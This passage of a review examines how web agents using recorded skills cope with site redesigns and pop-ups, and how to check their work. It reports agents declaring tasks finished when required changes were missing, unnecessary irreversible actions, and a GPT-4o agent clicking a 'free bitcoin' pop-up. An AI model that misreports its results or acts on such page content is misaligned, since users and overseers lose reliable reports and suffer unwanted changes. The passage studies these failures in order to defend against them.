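| AWM | 50.1 | 43.4 | 22.5 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| ASI | 53.7 | 48.8 | 24.4 | 41.8 | 33.2 | 15.8 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 28.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
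| WALT | 46.8 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 19.1 |
| Average | 46.4 | 41.1 | 22.0 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |

ASI fell from 53.65% on the old site to 41.84% on the new one, and to 15.79% on the new one with a pop-up. Chen and colleagues also pool the two versions, which gives 40.97% for plain sites, 35.23% for altered pages and 18.69% with pop-ups. The pooled figures don't show the effect of the redesign itself, which lowered scores by 11 points on average, while a single pop-up on the old site lowered them by 24.

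The pop-up result is weak evidence of how often recorded skills would fail in practice. In the earlier study of scripts on 120 live websites, the sites' own pop-ups affected only eight scripts. All three models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at closing a pop-up.

Storing skills as text rather than code didn't clearly reduce the loss from the redesign. AWM lost 9 points, ASI 12 and SkillWeaver 17, while WALT, whose skills are executable tools, lost only 6. AWM, ASI and WALT all scored between 41% and 42% on the new site, although they store skills in different forms. The four systems use different agent software, so these differences can't be attributed to the skill format alone.

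### How the runs failed

Chen and colleagues studied how each change caused failures by looking at Magento tasks that ASI with GPT-5 mini solved under the original conditions but failed after a change. Such runs reached the step limit in 9 of 10 cases with altered page details and 26 of 29 with pop-ups. These failures are at least easy to notice. In one run, a status filter had become a table header in the page's code, and the agent kept trying to select an option from it. In another, the agent asked whether it could proceed but never closed the pop-up.

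On the new version of the site, only 6 of 13 failed runs reached the limit. In one of the others, the agent had to find the total payment for the last five completed orders. On the old site, it opened the order table and gave the right total after five steps. On the new one, it failed silently, reporting an outdated figure after a single action without finding the page the orders had moved to.

This could harm an office user more than the pop-up failures, even though the redesign lowered the success rate less than the pop-ups did, because a wrong total may end up in the user's report. A run that stops at a pop-up leaves the report unwritten.

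### How much of the loss comes from the skills

The benchmark measures how agents with skills perform, which doesn't isolate the effect of the skills. ASI agents called a skill 0.16 times per task on average, WALT agents 0.09 times and SkillWeaver agents 1.35 times. The ASI and WALT agents therefore did most tasks with ordinary clicks and typing.

With GPT-5 mini, ASI made 5 skill calls per 100 tasks on the old site and 7 per 100 with the pop-up, while its success rate fell by 26 points. Even if every call was on a different task, calls were involved in at most 12 tasks per 100 across the two conditions, so they can explain at most 12 points of the drop. At least 14 points must come from something else, most obviously the agent's own difficulty with pop-ups. The 12-point limit applies only to the calls, since skill descriptions could still influence an agent that doesn't call any skills.

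Chen and colleagues don't report a control in which the same agents run without skills in all six conditions. A supplementary test on Magento comes close. They gave the agent a choice of four possible actions at each step, and it almost stopped using its skills, calling them about once per 100 tasks on the old version and practically never on the new one. Its success rate still fell from 48.1% on the old version to 32.5% on the new one. This was a single run on little more than 100 tasks, but it suggests that a redesign can lower an agent's success rate about as much when the agent hardly uses skills as when it does use them.

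A new version can also be easier than the old one. In another test on Magento, AWM completed 32.5% of tasks on the version where it learned its workflows and 49.1% on the newer one. The workflows can't have fitted the newer version better than the one they came from, so the newer version was probably easier for the agent to use. SkillShift-Bench has no human success rates, unlike TimeWarp, where people did equally well on every version. The change in an agent's score therefore reflects both the age of its skills and the difficulty of the new version.

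If outdated skills caused most of the loss, learning them again on the new site should recover it. On Magento, it didn't:

| ASI's skills | New site, altered page | New site, pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on the old site | 36.8 | 16.7 |
| Learned on the new site | 35.1 | 14.9 |

The percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, so each difference is only two tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that relearning doesn't solve the problem of conditions that change during a run, which makes sense for pop-ups. But they don't report the result for the plain new site, where fresh skills should help most, so it isn't known whether relearning after a redesign is worthwhile.

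These skills also came from agents rather than people. AWM and ASI learn only from tasks the agent has already completed, and ASI's agents completed barely half of them on the old site. A person's recording can show an agent how to do something it couldn't have worked out alone. *ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which curated skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 points, while skills that models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average. SkillShift-Bench may therefore understate what a good recorded skill can do, but it gives no reason to assume that such a skill would still work after a redesign.

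### Comparing actions with the current page

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the skills unchanged. They call it MPCR, and at each step it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes two actions, which can be ordinary clicks or skill calls.
2. A program checks whether each action's target exists on the page, is visible and enabled, and has nothing covering it.
3. The program scores the actions, lowering the score of any that look blocked without ruling them out. A hidden button may only need scrolling.
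4. A language model compares the two actions and this evidence, then picks one.

With GPT-5 mini and the same ASI skills, the average success rate rose from 37.90% to 41.26%:

| Condition | ASI | With MPCR |
|---|---|---|
| Old site | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Old site, altered page | 53.0 | 57.1 |
| Old site, pop-up | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| New site | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| New site, altered page | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| New site, pop-up | 17.8 | 20.0 |

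MPCR helped most with pop-ups on the old site. On the plain new site, it added only half a point, much less than on the old one, so the gap between the two versions of the site grew from 10 points to 13. MPCR improves the agent but does little to solve the problem of redesigns, because detecting that a button is visible doesn't establish that it's the right one.

Much of the gain came from having a model choose between two actions. In a test on Magento, the success rate was 32.7% when the agent took its first proposal. Comparing two proposals without checking the page raised it to 37.0%, and adding the page checks raised it to 39.2%. The checks also cut skill calls from 0.68 to 0.24 per task, mainly by avoiding skills that couldn't run. When the researchers replaced the model's choice with a coin toss, success fell to 8.1%. In a six-step task, a coin toss would pick the better of two actions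 at every step in 1.6% of runs.

### How much old experience to keep

MPCR is loosely based on a mathematical model that Chen and colleagues call SWOP, which asks how an agent should combine what its skills recommend with what has worked recently. It chooses an action $\omega$ in situation $\xi$ with probability

$$\hat\pi(\omega\mid\xi)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\omega\mid\xi)\,e^{\hat Q(\xi,\omega)/\alpha}.$$

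Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the agent's preference from its skills, and $\hat Q$ is an optimistic estimate of the action's value based on recent runs. The number $\alpha$ controls how far the evidence can move the agent from its original preference. Suppose an old skill gives a probability of 80% to opening the category menu and 20% to using a search box. If $\hat Q$ is 2 units higher for the search box and $\alpha$ is 1, the probability of using the search box rises to about 65%.

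The estimate uses only the last $W$ runs. A short window contains too little evidence, while a long one contains runs from before the latest changes. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the total loss over $K$ runs is at most about

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{W}}+W\,V_K,$$

where $V_K$ measures how much the site changes in total over those runs. The loss is relative to the best policy for each version of the site, with the same penalty for departing from the skills.

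The two terms are equal when $W=(K/V_K)^{2/3}$. For 1,000 runs with one unit of total change, the best window is the last 100 runs. If the site changes eight times as much, the best window is only the last 25, and the bound on the loss doubles. The constants are probably large for a real website, so these figures only show the proportions. With the best window, the average loss per run shrinks towards zero if the site changes less and less often. If the site keeps changing at the same rate, the agent is no longer guaranteed to catch up.

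The guarantee doesn't apply to MPCR, which checks the current page but doesn't estimate the value of actions from a window of past runs. The formula also requires knowing in advance how much the site will change, and a customer can't know a vendor's plans. The basic trade-off still applies to a skill library, where evidence from before a major redesign can do more harm than good.

### Repairing one step

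When a skill fails, ContractSkill changes the skill itself. Lu and colleagues convert a model's draft into a structured skill with a goal, preconditions, steps, expected results, recovery rules and a test for when to stop. Each step has a locator, an action, any values the action needs and a check to run afterwards. For the expense form, the check after choosing "Taxi" might confirm that the menu now shows "Taxi".

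When a step fails, a program returns an error code, and the code points to a likely repair:

| Problem | Typical repair | On the expense form |
|---|---|---|
| The element isn't there | Replace the locator | "Submit" is now "Send for approval" |
| The page is in the wrong state | Add a precondition | The employee must be logged in first |
| The expected result doesn't appear | Add a check for the missing result | The receipt must appear in the item before the agent continues |
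| The site rejects the input | Correct the value | The date needs a different format |

The system can also add a recovery action, such as closing a pop-up. Another error code covers runs that repeat actions without progress or take too many steps. The system keeps a repaired skill $s'$ only if it scores higher than the current one on

$$J(s)=\text{Succ}(s)-\lambda\,\text{Cost}(s)-\gamma\,\text{Edit}(s,s_0).$$

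Succ is task success, Cost is the number of actions or tool calls, and Edit measures the difference from the original draft $s_0$. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much extra success is needed to justify a longer run or a bigger change. Small edits are easier for a person to review than a rewritten skill, and they don't disturb the steps that still work.

Unlike locator repair, this can also change the checks and the values, but it still can't supply missing information such as a new project code.

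Testing a repair also means running the task again. Lu and colleagues did this on VisualWebArena and MiniWoB, two benchmarks where repeated attempts do no harm. On a live expenses system, trying three repairs could create three claims. The researchers asked whether the method improves success, whether local repair explains the improvement, and whether another model can use the repaired skill. They did not test learning a skill on one version of a site and repairing it on the next, so the method is promising but untested for redesigns.

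### Deciding what kind of knowledge was wrong

A site redesign can leave one part of a skill correct and make another part useless. *DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps two libraries of skills. Reasoning skills are texts about how to approach a task, and each describes a past mistake, the better approach and a way to check it. Interaction skills are programs that operate particular pages and adjust to the page as they run. The agent finds each skill through a description of the tasks and pages it suits.

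After a failed run, DRIVE uses a language model to decide which library to update. The model classifies the failure as an interaction problem if the agent could have succeeded with the same plan but different actions on the page, and as a reasoning problem otherwise. For example, if the vendor replaces the category menu with a search box, the employee's plan is still right, but the program for choosing a category needs to change. If the company starts requiring a manager's approval before a claim, the plan itself is wrong. DRIVE also turns successful runs into new interaction skills and removes skills that are outdated or duplicated.

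DRIVE averaged 52.8% on five kinds of WebArena site, 7.3 points above the same approach without skills, and its performance improved as it learned from more runs. SkillShift-Bench lacks this no-skill baseline. However, WebArena's sites stay the same, so the improvement shows learning from experience, not adaptation to a redesign.

The updates depend on correctly judging which runs succeeded. If DRIVE treated a confirmation page as proof of success, it could turn a run that submitted a claim with the wrong amount into a new skill.

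## Running a recorded skill without supervision

Suppose the employee's recorded skill now files one taxi claim every working day, about 22 a month, with nobody watching. When she supervised it, a skill that usually worked was good enough, because she could stop a bad run and finish the claim herself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs unsupervised.

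### Success on every run

Benchmarks usually report *average success*, the share of all runs that succeed. Some instead report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep the one that works, but nobody can file ten expense claims and keep the best. *Repeated-run reliability* is the probability that all $k$ runs of the same task succeed. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

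$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, two runs would both succeed 62% of the time. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

An agent can succeed at least once on many more tasks than it completes every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3, a computer-use agent, with GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but every time on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, although the tasks had not changed.

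In tests that ran the same agent three times on each task, its average success rate was 57.6%. If the agent had that chance of success on every task, all three runs would succeed 19% of the time. The actual figure was 45.4%, so the agent is dependable on some tasks and not on others. This is good news for a company that needs only one task done, but a single successful trial doesn't show whether the agent is dependable on that task. In these data, after one success at a task, the agent would succeed in both of the next two runs about 79% of the time.

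| Agent | Average success | All three runs succeed | All three, with cosmetic changes | All three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 67.3 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 38.2 |

The cosmetic changes made Claude significantly less reliable, even though they didn't affect how the tasks worked. Clearer instructions helped all three agents. The researchers wrote these instructions by consulting the program that scored the task, so they stated exactly what counted as success. A recorded skill can similarly describe how the finished claim should look.

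A fixed plan, which is closer to what a skill contains, helped less consistently. When the researchers built plans from earlier runs and refined them once, GPT-5's three-run reliability rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan, then recovered to 66.2% with the refined plan. The researchers also knew for certain which earlier runs had succeeded, which a company may not know.

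Newer models are only slightly more reliable than older ones, according to Rabanser and colleagues. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy improved much more than reliability. Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Part of that score is the average of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. An agent that always fails gets a 1 on this part, as does one that always succeeds, so consistency helps the employee only if the skill is also correct.

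### A month of daily claims

Suppose the skill succeeds on 95% of runs and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that all 22 runs in a month succeed is

$$0.95^{22} \approx 0.32.$$

A skill that runs 22 times a month and fails on 5% of runs has an expected $22 \times 0.05 = 1.1$ failures a month. If automatic checks catch 80% of failures, 0.22 a month go unnoticed, or between two and three a year. The skill would need to succeed on 99.8% of runs to have a 95% chance of a month without failures.

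Real failures may not be independent. Suppose instead that the skill works perfectly in 19 months out of 20, and in the other month a change to the form makes all 22 runs fail. The average is still 1.1 failures a month. But because the 22 failures share a cause, a check will probably either catch the problem on the first day or miss it every time. A check that catches 80% of failures could then catch every failure in four bad months and none in the fifth.

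The company also has to find out whether its skill succeeds 95% of the time. The vendors' help pages give no success rate, and an average over many customers' tasks would be a poor guide to one expense form. Twenty-two successes in a row are not enough evidence, because a skill with a 10% failure rate would manage that about one time in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the employee needs 59 consecutive successful runs, which take 2.7 months at one claim per working day.

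### When the website changes too

The website may not stay the same for 2.7 months. In the study of scripts on live websites, 81.7% of the repaired scripts failed when the researchers ran them again about six months later. If scripts break at a constant rate, the time in which half of them break is

$$t_{1/2}=6\times\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-0.817)}\approx 2.5\text{ months}.$$

About a quarter of the working scripts would break each month. If a script succeeds 95% of the time until the site changes, its chance of a month without failures would fall from 32% to about 24%. Half of the scripts would break before the employee finished her 59 test runs.

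This calculation is only an illustration. The scripts weren't fresh recordings, since the researchers had already repaired them by hand after they broke once. A single measurement after six months also can't show whether the scripts broke at a constant rate. The breakages may have come in bursts, and some sites probably change much faster than others. Most importantly, a script stops if it can't find its button, while a model reading a skill may look for another one. Agents with learned skills lost some of their success on newer versions of websites, but far less than four-fifths of it. The half-life of a skill could therefore be much longer than 2.5 months, but nobody has measured it for skills made from screen recordings.

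### Failures that stop the run and failures that don't

If the agent stops and reports that it can't find the cost-centre menu, the employee loses a few minutes and files the claim herself. A silent failure is worse because she doesn't know anything needs fixing. An adaptable agent can turn the first kind of failure into the second by trying until it finds something plausible to click. It will stop less often than a script, but some of the runs it completes will be wrong.

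Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested how often this happens. They ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, once normally and once with a deliberate obstacle, such as a decoy record, a server error, or a false "Saved" message. A competent user could detect and work around every obstacle. A program then checked whether the site's stored data included the required changes and whether protected data was untouched.

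The obstacles lowered the success rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 points, compared with 10 points for people on their first attempt. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The most harmful common obstacle was a false confirmation, in which the site returned a normal success response without saving anything. Agents failed 70% of the runs with this obstacle. They could have discovered the problem by reloading the record before finishing.

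Every one of these runs contained an obstacle, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to an ordinary working day. The 75% figure is more useful, although it depends on the mix of obstacles. If it applied to the expense skill, the agent would declare the claim finished in 0.8 of the 1.1 monthly failures. A company that relied on the agent's own report would then miss nearly four times as many failures as one whose checks catch 80%.

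Other studies also found that many failed runs end in a claim of success, though the share varies widely. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a system that divides desktop tasks among several agents reported success on 111 of its 125 failed tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by recent models. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This independent check may explain the low figure, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

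*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but fixed them only 19% of the time. If an agent running a skill unattended notices a mistake it can't fix, it should stop and tell someone, which is much easier to ask of it than a successful repair.

### Network errors and slow pages

Some failures have nothing to do with the skill or a redesign. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, placed a program between the agent and the website that could delay pages or replace them with errors. The agent and the site stayed the same, so any change in success came from the injected fault. They then asked the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error. These are the percentages of tasks completed, with GPT-4o as the model:

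| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42 | 2 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

The instruction helped on WebArena but made little difference on REAL, a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular websites. The size of the gain on WebVoyager is uncertain because the table's server-error figures imply 11 points, while the paper's text gives 0.25%.

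Many of the network failures were easy to notice. On WebArena, agents facing a network error often declared the task impossible almost at once, and the average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. Slow-loading JavaScript, the code that makes a page's controls work, was harder to recognise because the page could look nearly complete while its buttons did nothing.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably cope better. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into agents' tools with a probability of 20%, most of the models they tested lost little accuracy. Yin and colleagues found that obstacles requiring patience, such as slow or unreliable responses, caused some of the smallest drops. Temporary faults therefore probably endanger current agents less than false confirmations do.

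However, "refresh and try again" is bad advice at the last step. If an error appears after the agent clicks "Submit", the server may have saved the claim before the connection failed, so submitting again could create a duplicate. The skill should have the agent check the list for the claim first and submit again only if it isn't there.

### Checks before the run

A skill depends on facts about the outside world, and a program can test some of them before the agent starts. SkillGuard, from Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, does this for skills used in software development. It works in three steps:

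1. A program and a language model list everything in the skill that refers to the outside world, such as web addresses, software versions and settings.
2. The model decides whether the skill relies on each item or only mentions it. A version number in a comment is a mention, while the same number in an installation command is a requirement.
3. The program tests only the requirements. For each one, it compares the value with a known change or looks it up in a live source.

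A requirement of this kind is a *contract*. In the expense skill, the form's address and the existence of a "Taxi" category would be contracts, but a remark that the company adopted the system in 2024 would not.

Sorting the items before testing them prevents false alarms. A simpler monitor that tested every item directly raised false alarms in 40% of cases. SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, including 250 in which some value in the document had changed harmlessly. It detected 76% of real changes with the best language model and between 24% and 62% with the other four.

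In those tests, SkillGuard received information about what had changed. In a more realistic test, it checked 49 skills against live sources without that information. It detected 12 of the 22 outdated skills (55%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 current ones (7%), though reviewers later decided that those two were outdated as well. Ten of the 35 skills it didn't flag were outdated, so a clean result lowered the chance that a skill was outdated from 45% to 29%, which is useful but not enough to justify skipping the later checks.

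A failed contract also makes repair easier. A model fixed 10% of cases in one attempt when told only that the skill was outdated, and 78% when given the failed contract. It fixed none of the three cases where the login method had changed, because those required a new procedure rather than a new value.

In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) show why a company shouldn't wait for an outdated skill to raise an error. They use the term *silent staleness* for a skill that still loads and gives instructions after a new software release has made some of them wrong. For 105 releases of 57 software projects, they identified the lines in the project's skills that each release had made obsolete, a median of 92 lines per release. They then asked six agents to update the skills, giving them the exact code changes.

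The F1 score combines the share of obsolete lines that the agent changed with the share of its changed lines that were obsolete. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7%, and the weakest scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the obsolete lines, the most of any agent, but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were obsolete. On 20 of the hardest releases, telling the agents which files needed attention raised their average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

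These results concern software projects, and the study doesn't show how often skills become outdated, because the researchers chose releases they knew had affected the skills. Website customers have a harder problem in one respect, because vendors rarely give them an exact list of what changed. An unattended agent that rewrites its own skill after a redesign may leave old instructions in place or damage good ones, so a person should review the changes.

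For an expense form, a check before the run could open a blank claim and confirm that the expected fields and categories are there. It could also stop the run if it finds a required field that the skill doesn't include. It can't detect a rule that the site applies only after submission, such as a new spending limit.

### Checks during the run

A recorded skill can include a description of what the page should show after each step, as the skills in ContractSkill do. If the page shows something else, the agent can correct the step while that still takes only a click or two. A simple program should do the comparison wherever possible, since it won't accept a wrong entry such as "Mileage" just because the rest of the form looks right.

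The most valuable check comes just before the agent clicks "Submit", when a program can read the whole form back and compare it with the values the employee supplied. This would catch an amount typed into the wrong box after the form is redesigned, even if every typing action seemed to succeed.

The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings match their average success rate better than older models' did. On the general-assistant tasks, however, the ratings have not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and some of the newest models' ratings are worse at it. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the employee can't use its ratings to decide which claims to review.

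### Checks after the run

The best evidence that the agent filed a claim is the saved record. After the run, a separate program can open the list of claims, or query the expenses system directly, and compare that record with the original inputs. Yin and colleagues scored their agents this way, using two conditions that suit an office task well. Applied here, they require exactly one new claim with the right date, amount, category and receipt, and no change to any other record. The first condition catches missing and duplicate claims, and the second catches damage to other records.

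Asking another language model to read the log and decide whether the run succeeded works much less well. Advani tested five models as judges on the customer-service runs, measuring how often a judge rated a falsely claimed success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full specification of the task. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and agents write these whether or not the action worked. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on new tasks, but it needs labelled examples of past failures, which a company with one new skill won't have.

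Comparing the saved record with the inputs finds errors in carrying out the skill, but it can miss errors in the skill itself. If the skill wrongly assigns every taxi fare to "Sales", and the check uses the same rule, the wrong claim will pass. Someone who knows the expenses policy has to look at a few finished claims to find these errors.

Two checks help most when they don't share a weakness. If each independently catches 80% of failures, together they catch 96%, and adding the second cuts unnoticed failures from 0.22 to 0.04 a month. If both read the amount from the agent's notes instead of the receipt, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

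### Unattended, with approval, or recorded again

Whether to run a skill unattended depends on what an unnoticed mistake costs and how likely it is. Let $q$ be the chance that a run goes wrong, $d$ the share of those failures that checks catch in time to prevent harm, and $L$ the loss from one that gets through. If a person's approval costs $a$ per run and the approver catches every remaining error, approval is worthwhile when

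$$q(1-d)L > a.$$

With a 5% failure rate and checks that catch 80% of failures, one run in 100 goes wrong unnoticed. If approving each run takes a minute, approval is worthwhile only when an unnoticed mistake would create more than 100 minutes of work. The finance department might need ten minutes to correct a taxi fare filed under the wrong cost centre, so a skill that files taxi fares can run unattended. If a payment to the wrong supplier takes three hours to reverse, approval is worthwhile for a skill that makes payments.

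Reversibility affects both $L$ and $d$. If the site sends payments immediately, a check of the saved record comes too late. If the checks before payment catch half of the errors, the expected loss from the three-hour mistake rises from 1.8 to 4.5 minutes per run. Human approval would still be worthwhile even if the approver missed half of the remaining errors. The agent can fill in the form and stop before submitting it, so that the person only has to compare the supplier and the amount with the invoice.

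A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which were necessary for the task and 75% of which were irreversible. This is a good reason to give an unattended agent an account that can file claims but can't approve them, delete records or change bank details. Pop-ups are another reason. When Kara and colleagues showed agents one offering free bitcoin, the GPT-4o agent clicked its button on 109 of 112 tasks. Newer models may be less likely to click, but a restricted account limits the damage if they do.

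How often a person should review finished claims depends on how often the site changes. If a change makes every run fail silently, the skill will file about 11 wrong claims on average before a monthly review catches the problem, or two or three before a weekly review does. A site that changes every few weeks needs a weekly review, even if the skill worked perfectly last month.

| Situation | Sensible arrangement |
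|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap to undo, a program can check the saved record, and the site rarely changes | Run unattended and stop on any failed check |
| The same, but the site changes often | Run unattended, with a check before each run and a weekly review |
| Mistakes are cheap to undo, but no program can tell whether the result is right | Ask for approval, or review a sample if errors cost less than the approval |
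| A mistake is costly and hard to undo | Ask for approval just before the final step |
| The procedure has changed, or a check fails repeatedly | Stop, then repair or record again |

Some redesigns don't require a new recording. If the "Submit" button has been renamed "Send for approval", the agent may find it without help, or the employee can change one line of the skill. She should record the task again when the new version requires knowledge that the old recording doesn't contain, such as which project code to use.

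After the form changes, the skill needs a new period of supervised runs, because its earlier successes were on the old version. For taxi claims, where mistakes cost little, another 59 perfect runs would be excessive, and a week or two of supervision may be enough. For supplier payments on a site that changes every two months, the employee would never finish the 59 runs before the next change, so the approval step should stay.
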